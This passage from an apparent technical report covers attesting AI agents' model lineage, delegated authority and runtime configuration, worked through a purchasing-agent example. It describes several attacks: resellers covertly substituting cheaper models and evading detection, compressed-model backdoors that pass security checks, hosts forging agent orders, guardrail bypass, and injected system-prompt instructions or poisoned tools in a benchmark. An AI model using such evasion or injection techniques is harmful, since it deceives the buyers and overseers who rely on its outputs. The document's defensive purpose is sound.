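### Signing tools and bills of materials

Sharif (2026) observes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that each existing tool deals with one stage of a model's life. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software computes a digest of every file in a model's folder, including the small configuration files that affect how the model reads text. It lists the digests in an in-toto Statement and signs the list.

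A publisher can sign a model's files with its own key or through Sigstore, a free service that issues a certificate lasting a few minutes to anyone who logs in with an existing account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public transparency log. Either way, customers can detect any later change to the files. But the signature covers only the finished files and the signer's identity, so Anysphere could have signed Composer 2 without mentioning Moonshot.

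SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) comes from software publishing. Its provenance format has fields for all four parts of a chain statement: the output's digest, the build process and its settings, the inputs, and the platform that ran the build. At level 1 the provenance only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build platform signs it, and at level 3 the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps that users write. If the software firm ran its compression as a level 3 build, its own employees couldn't forge the claim that 5ac9 came from 91c7 without breaking into the platform. Even at level 3, however, the list of inputs is only best-effort, so a fine-tuning job could download training examples that the list omits.

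An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record which model a product's model descends from. The House chairs recommend creating such an inventory, along with a standard for recording where models come from. Sharif objects that these formats describe lineage without verifying it. A company that wants to hide a base model can leave it out of the inventory, signed or not.

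Sharif's draft, an individual proposal to the IETF, is meant to join the stages. It is dated 31 March 2026 and is set to expire on 2 October. It defines signed records for the training data, the weights, compression, deployment and each answer the model gives, and each record contains the digest of the previous one. The draft mentions fine-tuning but defines no record for it. The record for weights points to a training-data record but has no field for a parent model, so quill-2-purchasing would appear to have no parent.

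The compression record is more detailed. It holds digests of the source weights, the output and the conversion program, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Large errors in one layer might reveal that someone tampered with the weights during compression. Sharif also cites research that produced, with an 88.7 per cent success rate, compressed models that behaved maliciously yet passed standard security checks. The rounding errors might not expose such an attack, because they will look normal if the attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour. A supplier that cares about safety tests should therefore ask whether anyone tested the compressed version.

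### Testing weights for shared ancestry

The weights can provide evidence when a chain has a gap or a signer may be lying. Training begins from random numbers, and a fine-tuned copy usually stays measurably close to its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the hypothesis that two models were trained from independent random values. If they were, certain rearrangements of one model, such as renumbering the units in a layer, would be just as likely as the original. The test measures the similarity of the two models, repeats the measurement on many rearranged copies, and counts how often a copy scores as high as the original. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, it identified every related pair.

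Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a similarity score that perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models on two benchmarks. One benchmark used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The score also classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints correctly. It treats a distilled model, one trained to imitate another model's answers, as unrelated. This is correct for the weights, but it means a model can copy much of another's behaviour and still be classified as unrelated.

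Tests that use only a model's answers can be run even when its weights are secret. *Witness Overlap* (2026) re-ran one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 176 language models. The test identified 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of descent, but a negative result is weaker evidence against it, because the test missed about one descendant in eleven.

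A company might also claim that its model descends from a better one than it does. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested a method for rejecting such claims and reports a score of 0.977 for the Llama 3 family, meaning that a randomly chosen true descendant outranks a randomly chosen false one 97.7 per cent of the time. The error rate is a separate measure that depends on the cutoff the tester chooses.

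All these results depend on the researchers knowing the models' true parentage. Model-sharing sites have a "base model" tag, but *modelDNA* (2026) rejects it as a reference because the tool exists to check that tag. Its benchmark uses 15 models whose publishers documented their parentage elsewhere, such as in technical reports. The benchmark therefore relies on companies' disclosures about their own models, and covert derivation may look different. In practice, the supplier has neither model's weights and would need a laboratory to run the comparison. The record could then cite the laboratory's result as the basis for the parent claim.

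### Models behind an online service

If the purchasing agent instead sends its requests to the provider's online service, the claim about the model depends on the provider's endorsement. The endorsement may cover only a model's name, and the provider may later use that name for a different model. OpenAI, for example, has offered both "gpt-4o", which it redirected to newer versions, and dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A record that contains only the general name could stay accurate while the model changes. The manufacturer should use a dated name where one exists, although that doesn't show whether the provider compresses the model when demand is high.

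An endorsement can also cover individual answers. In Sharif's draft, the provider signs digests of the request, the answer and the weights, along with the time and a nonce. The manufacturer can't compare the weights digest with a file, but it can see when the digest changes, and it can keep the signed answers in case of a dispute. As of March 2026, Sharif knew of no production system that did this. A dishonest provider could still sign the expected digest while running a cheaper model, unless hardware measures the loaded model and protects the signing key.

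Some sellers appear to run a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. It tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of chosen questions. Eleven failed to match the advertised model, including two resellers' "GPT-5", which looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

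Four of the eleven are weak evidence of fraud, because the program matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would save no money by making that switch. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on six test services whose true models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Even a correct match didn't guarantee the expected quality. Gemini-2.5-flash from all three resellers matched the right model but scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, against 84 per cent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

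### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Simple checks do little to establish which model is answering. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of full-precision models from those of compressed copies, but accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because the operator can instruct it to give a different one. Comparing answers word for word fails too, because even with randomness switched off, no online service the researchers tried exactly reproduced the answers of their local copies.

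Log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely each word was under the model, worked better. They are sensitive enough to reveal compression, but the tester needs a genuine copy of the model, and a provider can stop reporting the numbers. A provider might also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

A seller can make detection even harder by substituting only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues examined the model equality test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares two large samples of answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model, the test did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the service with a genuine local copy. It uses ordinary-looking questions, so the seller can't easily spot it.

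Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, went after partial substitution directly. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising that model finds it. For each token (a word or part of a word) at position *t*, let *s* be the surprise, *H* the surprise the model would expect on average, and *σ²* the variance. The answer's score is

*z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)*

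An honest seller may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and this shifts all the scores together. The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero. After this adjustment, a substituted model still produces some answers that stand out, with *z* above 3. The test counts these answers and flags the service if there are more than honest settings produce, which is between five and eight in 200.

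Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a seller that replaced 10 per cent of answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
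| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The bottom row matters most for an attestation record, because a supplier might get an older release if an update went wrong or a provider quietly rolled one back. Even at a substitution rate of 25 per cent, the test caught the developer's own copy of the older release in at most 7 per cent of audits with long answers. The test also flagged one service in 79 to 99 per cent of audits because the service adds its own instructions to each request, which it openly documents. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as GPT-6.

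*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller with the official service, so it doesn't need the model's weights. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, since other models are unlikely to repeat the same mistake. It then estimates how often the official service contradicts itself and tests whether the reseller differs from it more often than that. If the official service contradicts itself on at most 15 per cent of questions, an honest reseller would differ from it on 30 or more out of 100 only about once in 10,000 audits.

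Fang and colleagues' method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense among 16 models. It raised no false alarms in 46 trials without a substitution, but a true false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent could also give that result. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents after the initial set-up. The method treats the official service as correct by definition, so it can expose a reseller that substitutes a model but not a provider that changes its own.

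The error rates in these studies aren't directly comparable, because each team adapts its rivals' tests to its own conditions. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Gao, Liang and Guestrin caught none of the 10 per cent substitutions, although Zhu and colleagues report that theirs outperformed earlier methods. A record could support a claim about a hosted model by citing a recent substitution test, with its date and the number of requests. A pass would cover only the period tested, since the seller could switch models afterwards.

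### Training data

Claims about training data are the weakest claims about a model's origin, because the machine running the agent doesn't have the data and can't measure a training run that has already finished.

In Sharif's draft, the provider computes a digest of every training document, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the provider signs the last digest, called the root. The provider can later prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing its digest and the few others needed to recompute the root. Sharif's example has 15 million documents, and a proof for one of them needs about 24 other digests.

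The proof shows that the document was in the collection that the provider hashed, but not that the provider trained the model on that collection, or only on it. Sharif's example also sets the field `all_licensed` to `true`, which is only a self-assertion.

A provider's claim that it did not use certain data, such as pirated books or the supplier's price lists, is harder to support. Even small omissions can matter. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, which would be one in every 60,000 documents in the example collection. Answers copied from another company's model pose a similar problem, because a digest of the training collection would cover the copied text without revealing who produced it. According to Smalley, the House report cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest such answers from American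 models.

To tie the training data to the finished weights, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) that the trainer save copies of the model at intervals and log the data used in between. A checker repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved copies, allowing for small differences in arithmetic. Other researchers then found ways to forge these logs.

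Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which adds two safeguards. The trainer commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, which leaves less room to tailor the run afterwards. The checker also tests saved copies of the model on the data in the log. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so if a copy shows no such improvement, the trainer probably didn't use that data. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack known at the time.

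The checker needs the training data, the saved copies and enough computing power to repeat part of the run. A provider might share the data and copies with an auditor but is unlikely to share them with every bearings supplier. A cryptographic proof could in principle keep the data and weights secret, but Cai and colleagues note that such proofs already take a great deal of computation for a large model's answers, and training a model takes far more computation than producing an answer.

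Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. If the provider made quill-2-purchasing by fine-tuning quill-2 on 20,000 past orders in one afternoon, an auditor could repeat the job and check that the result comes close to the published weights. The supplier would still have to trust the provider's account of the trillions of words used to train quill-2 itself.

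## Claims about who directs, changes and stops the agent

Even a supplier that knows exactly which model the agent runs needs to know who can give the agent orders, alter it or switch it off. The example record contains two claims about this: the manufacturer's duty manager may stop the agent, and the software firm may change the agent's tools and standing instructions. Only the manufacturer vouches for these claims.

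### Six powers and four parties

Control authority consists of several powers, and different parties can hold them. The table shows how the contracts in the bearings case might divide six of these powers, assuming the model runs in a TEE on the cloud host's machine. The "system prompt" is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any task.

| Power | Manufacturer | Software firm | Model provider | Cloud host |
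|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent | Yes, sets its purchasing tasks | Only through the system prompt | No | No |
| Grant permissions | Yes, sets spending limits and opens supplier accounts | No, but chooses which tools exist | No | No |
| Change the model or system prompt | May refuse a change | Yes, writes and installs changes | May release a new version but not install it | No |
| Suspend the agent | Yes, through the duty manager | Yes, if its program has a fault | No | Yes, over unpaid bills or a security emergency |
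| Read its data | Yes | Only error logs that the manufacturer shares | No | No |
| Hold its signing key | Decides which key the record lists | No | No | Stores the key inside the TEE, where its staff can't read it |

The agent profile by Messous and colleagues has one field for control, which identifies the owner. Here that would presumably be the manufacturer, so the supplier would know whom to invoice. But if a bad edit to the system prompt made the agent repeat its order every ten minutes, the manufacturer could stop the agent, but only the software firm could repair it. The cloud host could also stop it if nobody at the manufacturer answered the phone.

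The powers can also pass to someone else while the owner stays the same. If the manufacturer moves the agent to the model provider's online service, the provider can then read every request and cut the agent off, but an owner field would not show the change.

A more useful claim covers one power at a time. It states who holds the power, how to contact them, any limits, and whether they may pass the power on. The supplier won't need all six claims for every order. For the bearings, it mostly cares who granted the spending permission and who can suspend the agent. Before sending the agent a confidential price list, it would also want to know who can read the agent's data.

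### Checking a chain of delegation

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. In the paper's design, the user issues a signed credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, the permissions and their limits, and information about the user. The credential must link cryptographically to the user's digital identity, which could be an email account, an account at the user's employer or something more robust.

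The service can also read the agent's limits from the credential. A user can write "spend no more than 50,000 euros" in the agent's prompt, but the model may not follow this instruction, or a manipulative message may override it, and the supplier never sees it. If the limit is in a signed credential, the supplier can refuse a larger order itself.

Companies usually need more than one step of delegation, because a company can act only through people. In the example below, the manufacturer authorises its head of purchasing, who authorises the purchasing agent, which authorises a sub-agent that handles only bearings.

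| Delegator | Recipient | Scope | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| pumps.example | Head of purchasing | Machine parts, up to €100,000 per order, may delegate | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Head of purchasing | Purchasing agent | Machine parts, up to €50,000 per order, may delegate | 1 November to 31 December 2026 |
| Purchasing agent | Bearings sub-agent | Bearings, up to €45,000 per order, may not delegate | 1 December 2026, 08:00 to 20:00 |

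The supplier applies four tests to each link:

1. The signature is valid under the delegator's key.
2. The delegator held the power and was free to pass it on.
3. The scope is no wider than the scope of the parent link.
4. The dates lie inside the dates of the parent link.

If link *i* has scope *Sᵢ* and runs from *aᵢ* to *bᵢ*, the tests of scope and dates are

*Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ* and *aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ < bᵢ₊₁ ≤ bᵢ*

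Suppose the sub-agent sends its order for 40,000 euros at 10:15 on 1 December. The supplier checks the first link with the manufacturer's key, which it holds as a trust anchor. That link contains the public key of the head of purchasing, which verifies the second link, and so on down to the sub-agent's key, which verifies the order. Each delegator is the recipient of the previous link and has permission to delegate. No link grants more than the previous one, since bearings are machine parts, the limits fall from 100,000 to 50,000 to 45,000 euros, and each period fits inside the one before. The order is within the last limit, so the chain passes.

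Suppose a deputy buyer signs the agent's grant while the head of purchasing is on holiday. The manufacturer lets the deputy buy machine parts for up to 25,000 euros per order and delegate that power, but the deputy copies the old grant and leaves the limit at 50,000. All the signatures are genuine, the dates fit, and the sub-agent's limit is still lower than the agent's. The chain still fails because the agent's limit exceeds the deputy's. A supplier that checked only the signatures, or only the last link, would accept an order placed without valid authority.

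The supplier could still accept smaller orders by applying the lowest limit in the chain, here 25,000 euros. Rejecting the whole chain is safer, because a grant that exceeds its parent means that someone has made a mistake or is cheating. Even if the chain passes, the supplier has to check separately whether any link has since been withdrawn.

The four tests don't limit total spending, so the sub-agent could send five orders for 40,000 euros in one morning and each would pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks people and agents against the same record of the organisation's delegated powers. Before issuing a single-use credential, the protocol reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a limit on total spending. The supplier can't track total spending alone because it doesn't see the agent's orders to other firms.

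The tests also don't show that the original scope was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that cryptography can stop later links from widening a permission, but the choice of permission may depend on a model. If the purchasing agent misread its task and authorised the sub-agent to buy 45,000 euros' worth of the wrong bearings, the chain would still pass the tests.

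*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) adds that everyone in the chain must act on behalf of the same party. Suppose the bearings sub-agent belongs to a purchasing platform that serves twenty manufacturers. It has general permission to place orders, but somebody could trick it into charging one manufacturer's order to another's account. The supplier therefore has to check both that the sub-agent may order and that the manufacturer it is ordering for may use the account.

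Reece's document is an individual IETF draft from August 2026 that sets requirements without proposing a mechanism. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism both lets a company verify such a chain from another organisation locally, without contacting that organisation, and supports withdrawal and audit across the two. Proposals are appearing quickly. In September, Rafael Asor announced a revised draft on the IETF working group's mailing list. It covers narrowing authority along chains of agents and includes test data for checking that different implementations agree.

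### Tying a key to a company

The chain starts with the manufacturer's key, so the supplier must know that this key belongs to the manufacturer. The easiest evidence to obtain is control of an internet domain. A certificate authority gives the applicant a random value to publish on the website or in the domain's name-server records. If the authority finds the value there, it signs a certificate for the applicant's key. This shows that the applicant controlled pumps.example that day, but a fraudster can register pumps-orders.example and pass the same check for it.

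Company registers list each company's legal name, number and address, and often the people who may sign for it. Germany's commercial register, for example, lists managing directors and states whether each may act alone. The supplier can use the entry to judge whether the person who signed the first link had the authority to. But registers don't generally list public keys, so someone has to compare the applicant with the register entry and vouch for the key. Certificate authorities do this for certificates that include a company's name. In the European Union, supervised providers do it for qualified electronic seals, which are a company's equivalent of a personal signature.

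The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The code is public, so anyone can copy it. GLEIF's verifiable LEI adds signed credentials. An issuer authorised by GLEIF checks the company and signs a credential that ties the LEI to the company's key. Further credentials tie individual people to their roles. A supplier with GLEIF's key as its trust anchor could verify that a key belongs to the manufacturer's head of purchasing, even if it had never dealt with that person or the manufacturer. A job title doesn't include a spending limit, so the manufacturer would still have to sign the authorisation to spend up to 100,000 euros.

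Reece distinguishes obtaining a company's key from knowing that it belongs to the real company. Software can automate the first, but the second always depends on initially identifying the company. The supplier needs to do this only once, because it can store the key and accept a replacement signed with the old one. For a first order worth 40,000 euros, it might reasonably phone the manufacturer, using a number from the company register rather than the one in the order.

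### Tokens and human approval

An IETF working-group draft known as AIMS (agent identity management system) replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The July version of the earlier draft shows how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents, and defines no new protocol.

In the scheme by Kasselman and colleagues, an access token has separate fields for the agent (`client_id`) and the user or system it acts for (`sub`). The service must use both to decide whether to allow a request. If the agent used the head of purchasing's password instead, the supplier couldn't tell whether a person or the agent had placed an order. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that a malicious message can't cause the model to reveal them.

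An order for 40,000 euros also needs a named person's approval under the manufacturer's rules. Suppose the agent's window displays the order and the head of purchasing clicks "Approve". According to Kasselman and colleagues, the agent has to link this click to a grant from the authorization server, because the click is not an authorization by itself. The agent could, for example, have the server send a notification to the approver's phone. The rule makes sense because the agent's own software controls the window and could display one amount and send another, or report a click that never happened.

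The supplier may also be unable to see the click. An individual IETF draft from June 2026 makes this point and proposes that the service itself request approval for the specific transaction. The approver can then be someone other than the user in the token, such as a finance director. However the approval is obtained, its value to the supplier depends partly on who records it.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that the notification method they recommend fits poorly when an agent needs approval partway through a task. At a June meeting, the IETF working group debated whether the application should handle such approvals instead, according to the minutes. The draft also does not settle how an agent should translate a task in ordinary language into the permissions it requests.

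Reece sets stricter conditions for consequential actions. The approval must cover the exact action, including its details and the company it is for, and can be used only once. If the head of purchasing approves 400 bearings for 40,000 euros, the sub-agent can't change the quantity or reuse the approval. The signature can't prove that the approver understood the order. A delegator can add a requirement for human approval but can't remove one.

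A valid chain also proves little if the agent can place orders without using its own credential. Suppose the head of purchasing once saved a password for the supplier's web shop on the agent's machine. The agent could log in as that person and order anything the account allows, regardless of the limits in its own credential. Reece notes that no document can then prove that the approver was someone other than the agent. The manufacturer has to keep such passwords away from the agent, and the supplier can help by refusing automated orders placed through human logins, if it can recognise them.

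### Authorised control and actual control

A contract can forbid the cloud host from giving the agent instructions, but the host still runs the machine. Without hardware protection, its staff could edit an order after the model has written it, or copy the signing key from the machine's memory and sign their own orders. The supplier could not tell these orders from the agent's.

Platforms that run many customers' agents may hold the signing power by design. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual IETF draft written at Anthropic, the platform signs each agent's grant with a key for that agent's customer. Services then need to establish trust in the issuer only once, but they have to trust the platform to sign only for agents that the customer runs.

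Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, treat the host as the attacker. They use "host" to mean whoever controls the software that runs the agent, which could be the manufacturer. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and argue that earlier schemes, including the delegation credentials of South and colleagues, don't show whether the agent produced an action or the host forged it.

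Their proposal starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools, with the method for verifying each. The agent's identifier is the digest of this document, so changing the model or a tool changes the identifier. The agent supplies a proof with each output. The checker confirms that the proof is valid, that the request to the model followed the declared template, and that the output appears in the model's answer.

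For models behind an online service, Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the service, so neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the conversation, but the notary signs a commitment to it, and the host can later reveal selected parts. If the host changed 40,000 euros to 400,000 after the model answered, the order would no longer match the notarised answer. The service needs no changes. Sending requests through a proxy inside a TEE instead is faster, but lets the proxy read everything.

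The proxy made single requests between 0 and about 20 per cent slower. Web Proofs made the first message of a conversation about 15 to 80 per cent slower, and the delay grew as the conversation became longer:

| Model | Direct request | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
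| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues say their method typically takes less than three times as long as a direct request. But by the 32nd message, four of the five models exceeded this, and the smallest took almost eight times as long as a direct request. They suggest that the agent periodically summarise its earlier messages to keep conversations short. They also built a trading agent that attached a proof to each decision. Over 20 runs of each version, decisions took an average of 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof for the model and 4.2 seconds with the proxy. A few extra seconds would hardly matter for a bearings order.

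Even with the proofs, the host has considerable influence. It can delay or withhold an answer, or run the agent ten times and send only the order it prefers. It can also present an old proof again, because the scheme doesn't yet guarantee freshness. The scheme assumes that the notary is honest and that the online service runs the model it advertises, so it wouldn't catch the resellers that substitute cheaper models. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate outputs, and leave making an agent independent of its host to future work.

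How much interference with an agent matters depends on who interferes. If the cloud host forges an order, the manufacturer may refuse to pay the supplier for it. If one of the manufacturer's own buyers overrides the agent and changes the quantity, the supplier loses little, because the manufacturer still owes the money. Such an override matters more when people trust an agent because nobody is supposed to steer it, such as one that manages a shared fund or settles disputes.

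### A developer's influence as a security risk

The central question in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government was what a developer could do to its own model. Anthropic had objected to the possible use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.

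On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found it reasonable to fear that "Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised under its contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

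The court was concerned with what Anthropic might do, and the arguments involved several different powers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas distinguished the worry about a real-time "kill switch" from the worry that the model is unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and pointed out that Anthropic might impose new restrictions.

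An attestation record could address only part of this. If the Pentagon ran a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines, a digest would reveal any later change to them, and a control claim could state that Anthropic could not switch the copy off. Neither would show whether Anthropic had trained a restriction into the weights before delivery, or what it might build into the next version.

Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that the government had made two designations under different statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the parallel designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" and finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider its decision (Law360, *Anthropic Urges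 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

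## Claims about the conditions the agent runs under

The purchasing agent could behave differently even if its weights and the people who control it stay the same. The software firm might reword the system prompt, or the manufacturer might connect a new tool. The example record covers only two such conditions, the policy file, which it identifies by digest, and the rule that a named person approves orders above 10,000 euros.

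### What can change while the weights stay the same

| Condition | What a record can contain | What a digest covers |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Digest of the exact text | The fixed text, but not details that the program inserts at run time, such as the date |
| Tools and their versions | Name, version and digest of each tool's code, or the address and description of a tool on another company's server | Local code. The operator of a remote tool can change it without changing the description |
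| Memory | Digest of everything stored at a stated time | That moment only, since each new entry changes the digest |
| Permissions | Lists of permitted and forbidden actions, with limits | The lists. Actual access depends on accounts in other systems |
| Policy file | Digest of the file, and whether violations are blocked or only reported | The rules as written |
| Monitoring | Digest of the monitor's settings, and who receives its alerts | The settings, but not whether anyone reads the alerts |
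| Data location | The cloud host's statement of the country or data centre | Nothing, because a location isn't a file |

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would add the hosting platform, the accountable owner and when the configuration was in force. They also want a record of which agents may delegate to which when several work together. They attach all this to a deployment rather than a product, because the same product carries less risk with read-only access to a test system than with live credentials.

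As with the weights, the supplier can compare the system prompt's digest with the one from the last successful order without seeing the prompt. The supplier can also check the digest against the one in an audit report to find out whether the auditor examined this version.

Microsoft's design *0029 policy distribution and registries* computes a SHA-256 digest over each policy file's raw bytes, so even adding a comment changes the digest. A policy that builds on another must also specify that policy's exact digest. Otherwise, someone could change the rules in effect by editing a file that the main one refers to.

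### A policy that exists, was loaded and was enforced

Suppose the policy file in the example record contains the rule requiring approval above 10,000 euros. The manufacturer could make three claims about this file, and each could be true while a bad order still reaches the supplier.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | A file that matches the digest | The agent's machine uses a different file |
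| The machine loaded it | A hardware measurement of the file | The software only reports violations, or the order takes a route that the software doesn't check |
| The software enforced it on this order | A signed decision tied to this order, and a record of what happened next | The rule itself is too weak |

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* pairs a policy digest with the setting `"enforcement_mode": "enforce"`. If the supplier trusts the gateway that produced the record, these two fields establish which rules the gateway loaded and that it was set to block violations. They don't show what the gateway decided about any particular tool call.

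The enforcement mode matters as much as the policy digest. According to *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the documentation for the cMCP gateway, the hardware report includes the digest before any code runs. But the sample configuration sets the mode to "advisory", which reports violations without blocking them. A supplier that checked only the digest couldn't tell whether the gateway blocks violations or only reports them.

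An "enforce" setting also applies only to the traffic that the software inspects. Microsoft's *mcp governance* describes a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy checks messages that call a tool and forwards all others unchanged, so it would not apply its rules to MCP messages for reading documents, for example.

Evidence that a policy was enforced has to concern a single action. The automation company UiPath logs each policy decision and records whether its software enforced the decision or only simulated it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes two signed statements, one for the decision and one for what the agent then did. The checker confirms that both refer to the same request and marks missing or contradictory events as gaps. Linking the statements matters because a valid signature doesn't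 show that a record includes every relevant fact, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) check actions directly by comparing an agent's file access, network connections and tool use with a signed profile of what its job allows.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, produced hardware-signed evidence for individual responses. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks unacceptable ones. Theirs is open source and runs in a TEE, inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's messages. The TEE measures the wrapper, which gives a digest *m*, and the developer then loads the agent, which stays private. For a request *x* and a response *r*, the wrapper computes

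*d = H(x, r)*

and the TEE signs *m* and *d* together. The user works out the expected *m* from the published code and recomputes *d* from the messages. If both match and the signature is valid, this guardrail ran on this response.

The check detected every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed report and 100 to the response. Guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer in a TEE than outside one. The TEE machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

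The proof doesn't cover the agent itself, so the developer can change its prompt or model without affecting *m*. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompt text into the TEE, not executable code.

Even perfect evidence that a policy is enforced doesn't show that the policy is good, as the Agentic AI Foundation also notes about hardware-attested policy checks. If the manufacturer's policy file required approval only for orders above 10 million euros, it would still have a valid digest, load correctly and apply to every order. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source guardrail and find ways past it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising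 their proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. The supplier has to read the rules itself or rely on someone who has.

### Checking the configuration before the model runs

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain measured how often checking the configuration stops an attack. They simulated eight organisations whose agents handle student records, and ran 14 kinds of attack on two of them. They tried each attack on five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions, and five judge models voted on the outcome.

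Just before the model runs, a monitor checks which model it is, the module and function name of one tool (a web search), and the SHA-256 digest of the system prompt. It blocks the request if any of these differs from its approved value.

| Attack | Stopped without this check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace the search tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
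| Add a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Some attacks failed even without the check because the agent's model refused to comply. Only the check stopped the model swap, because the substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, carried out the task.

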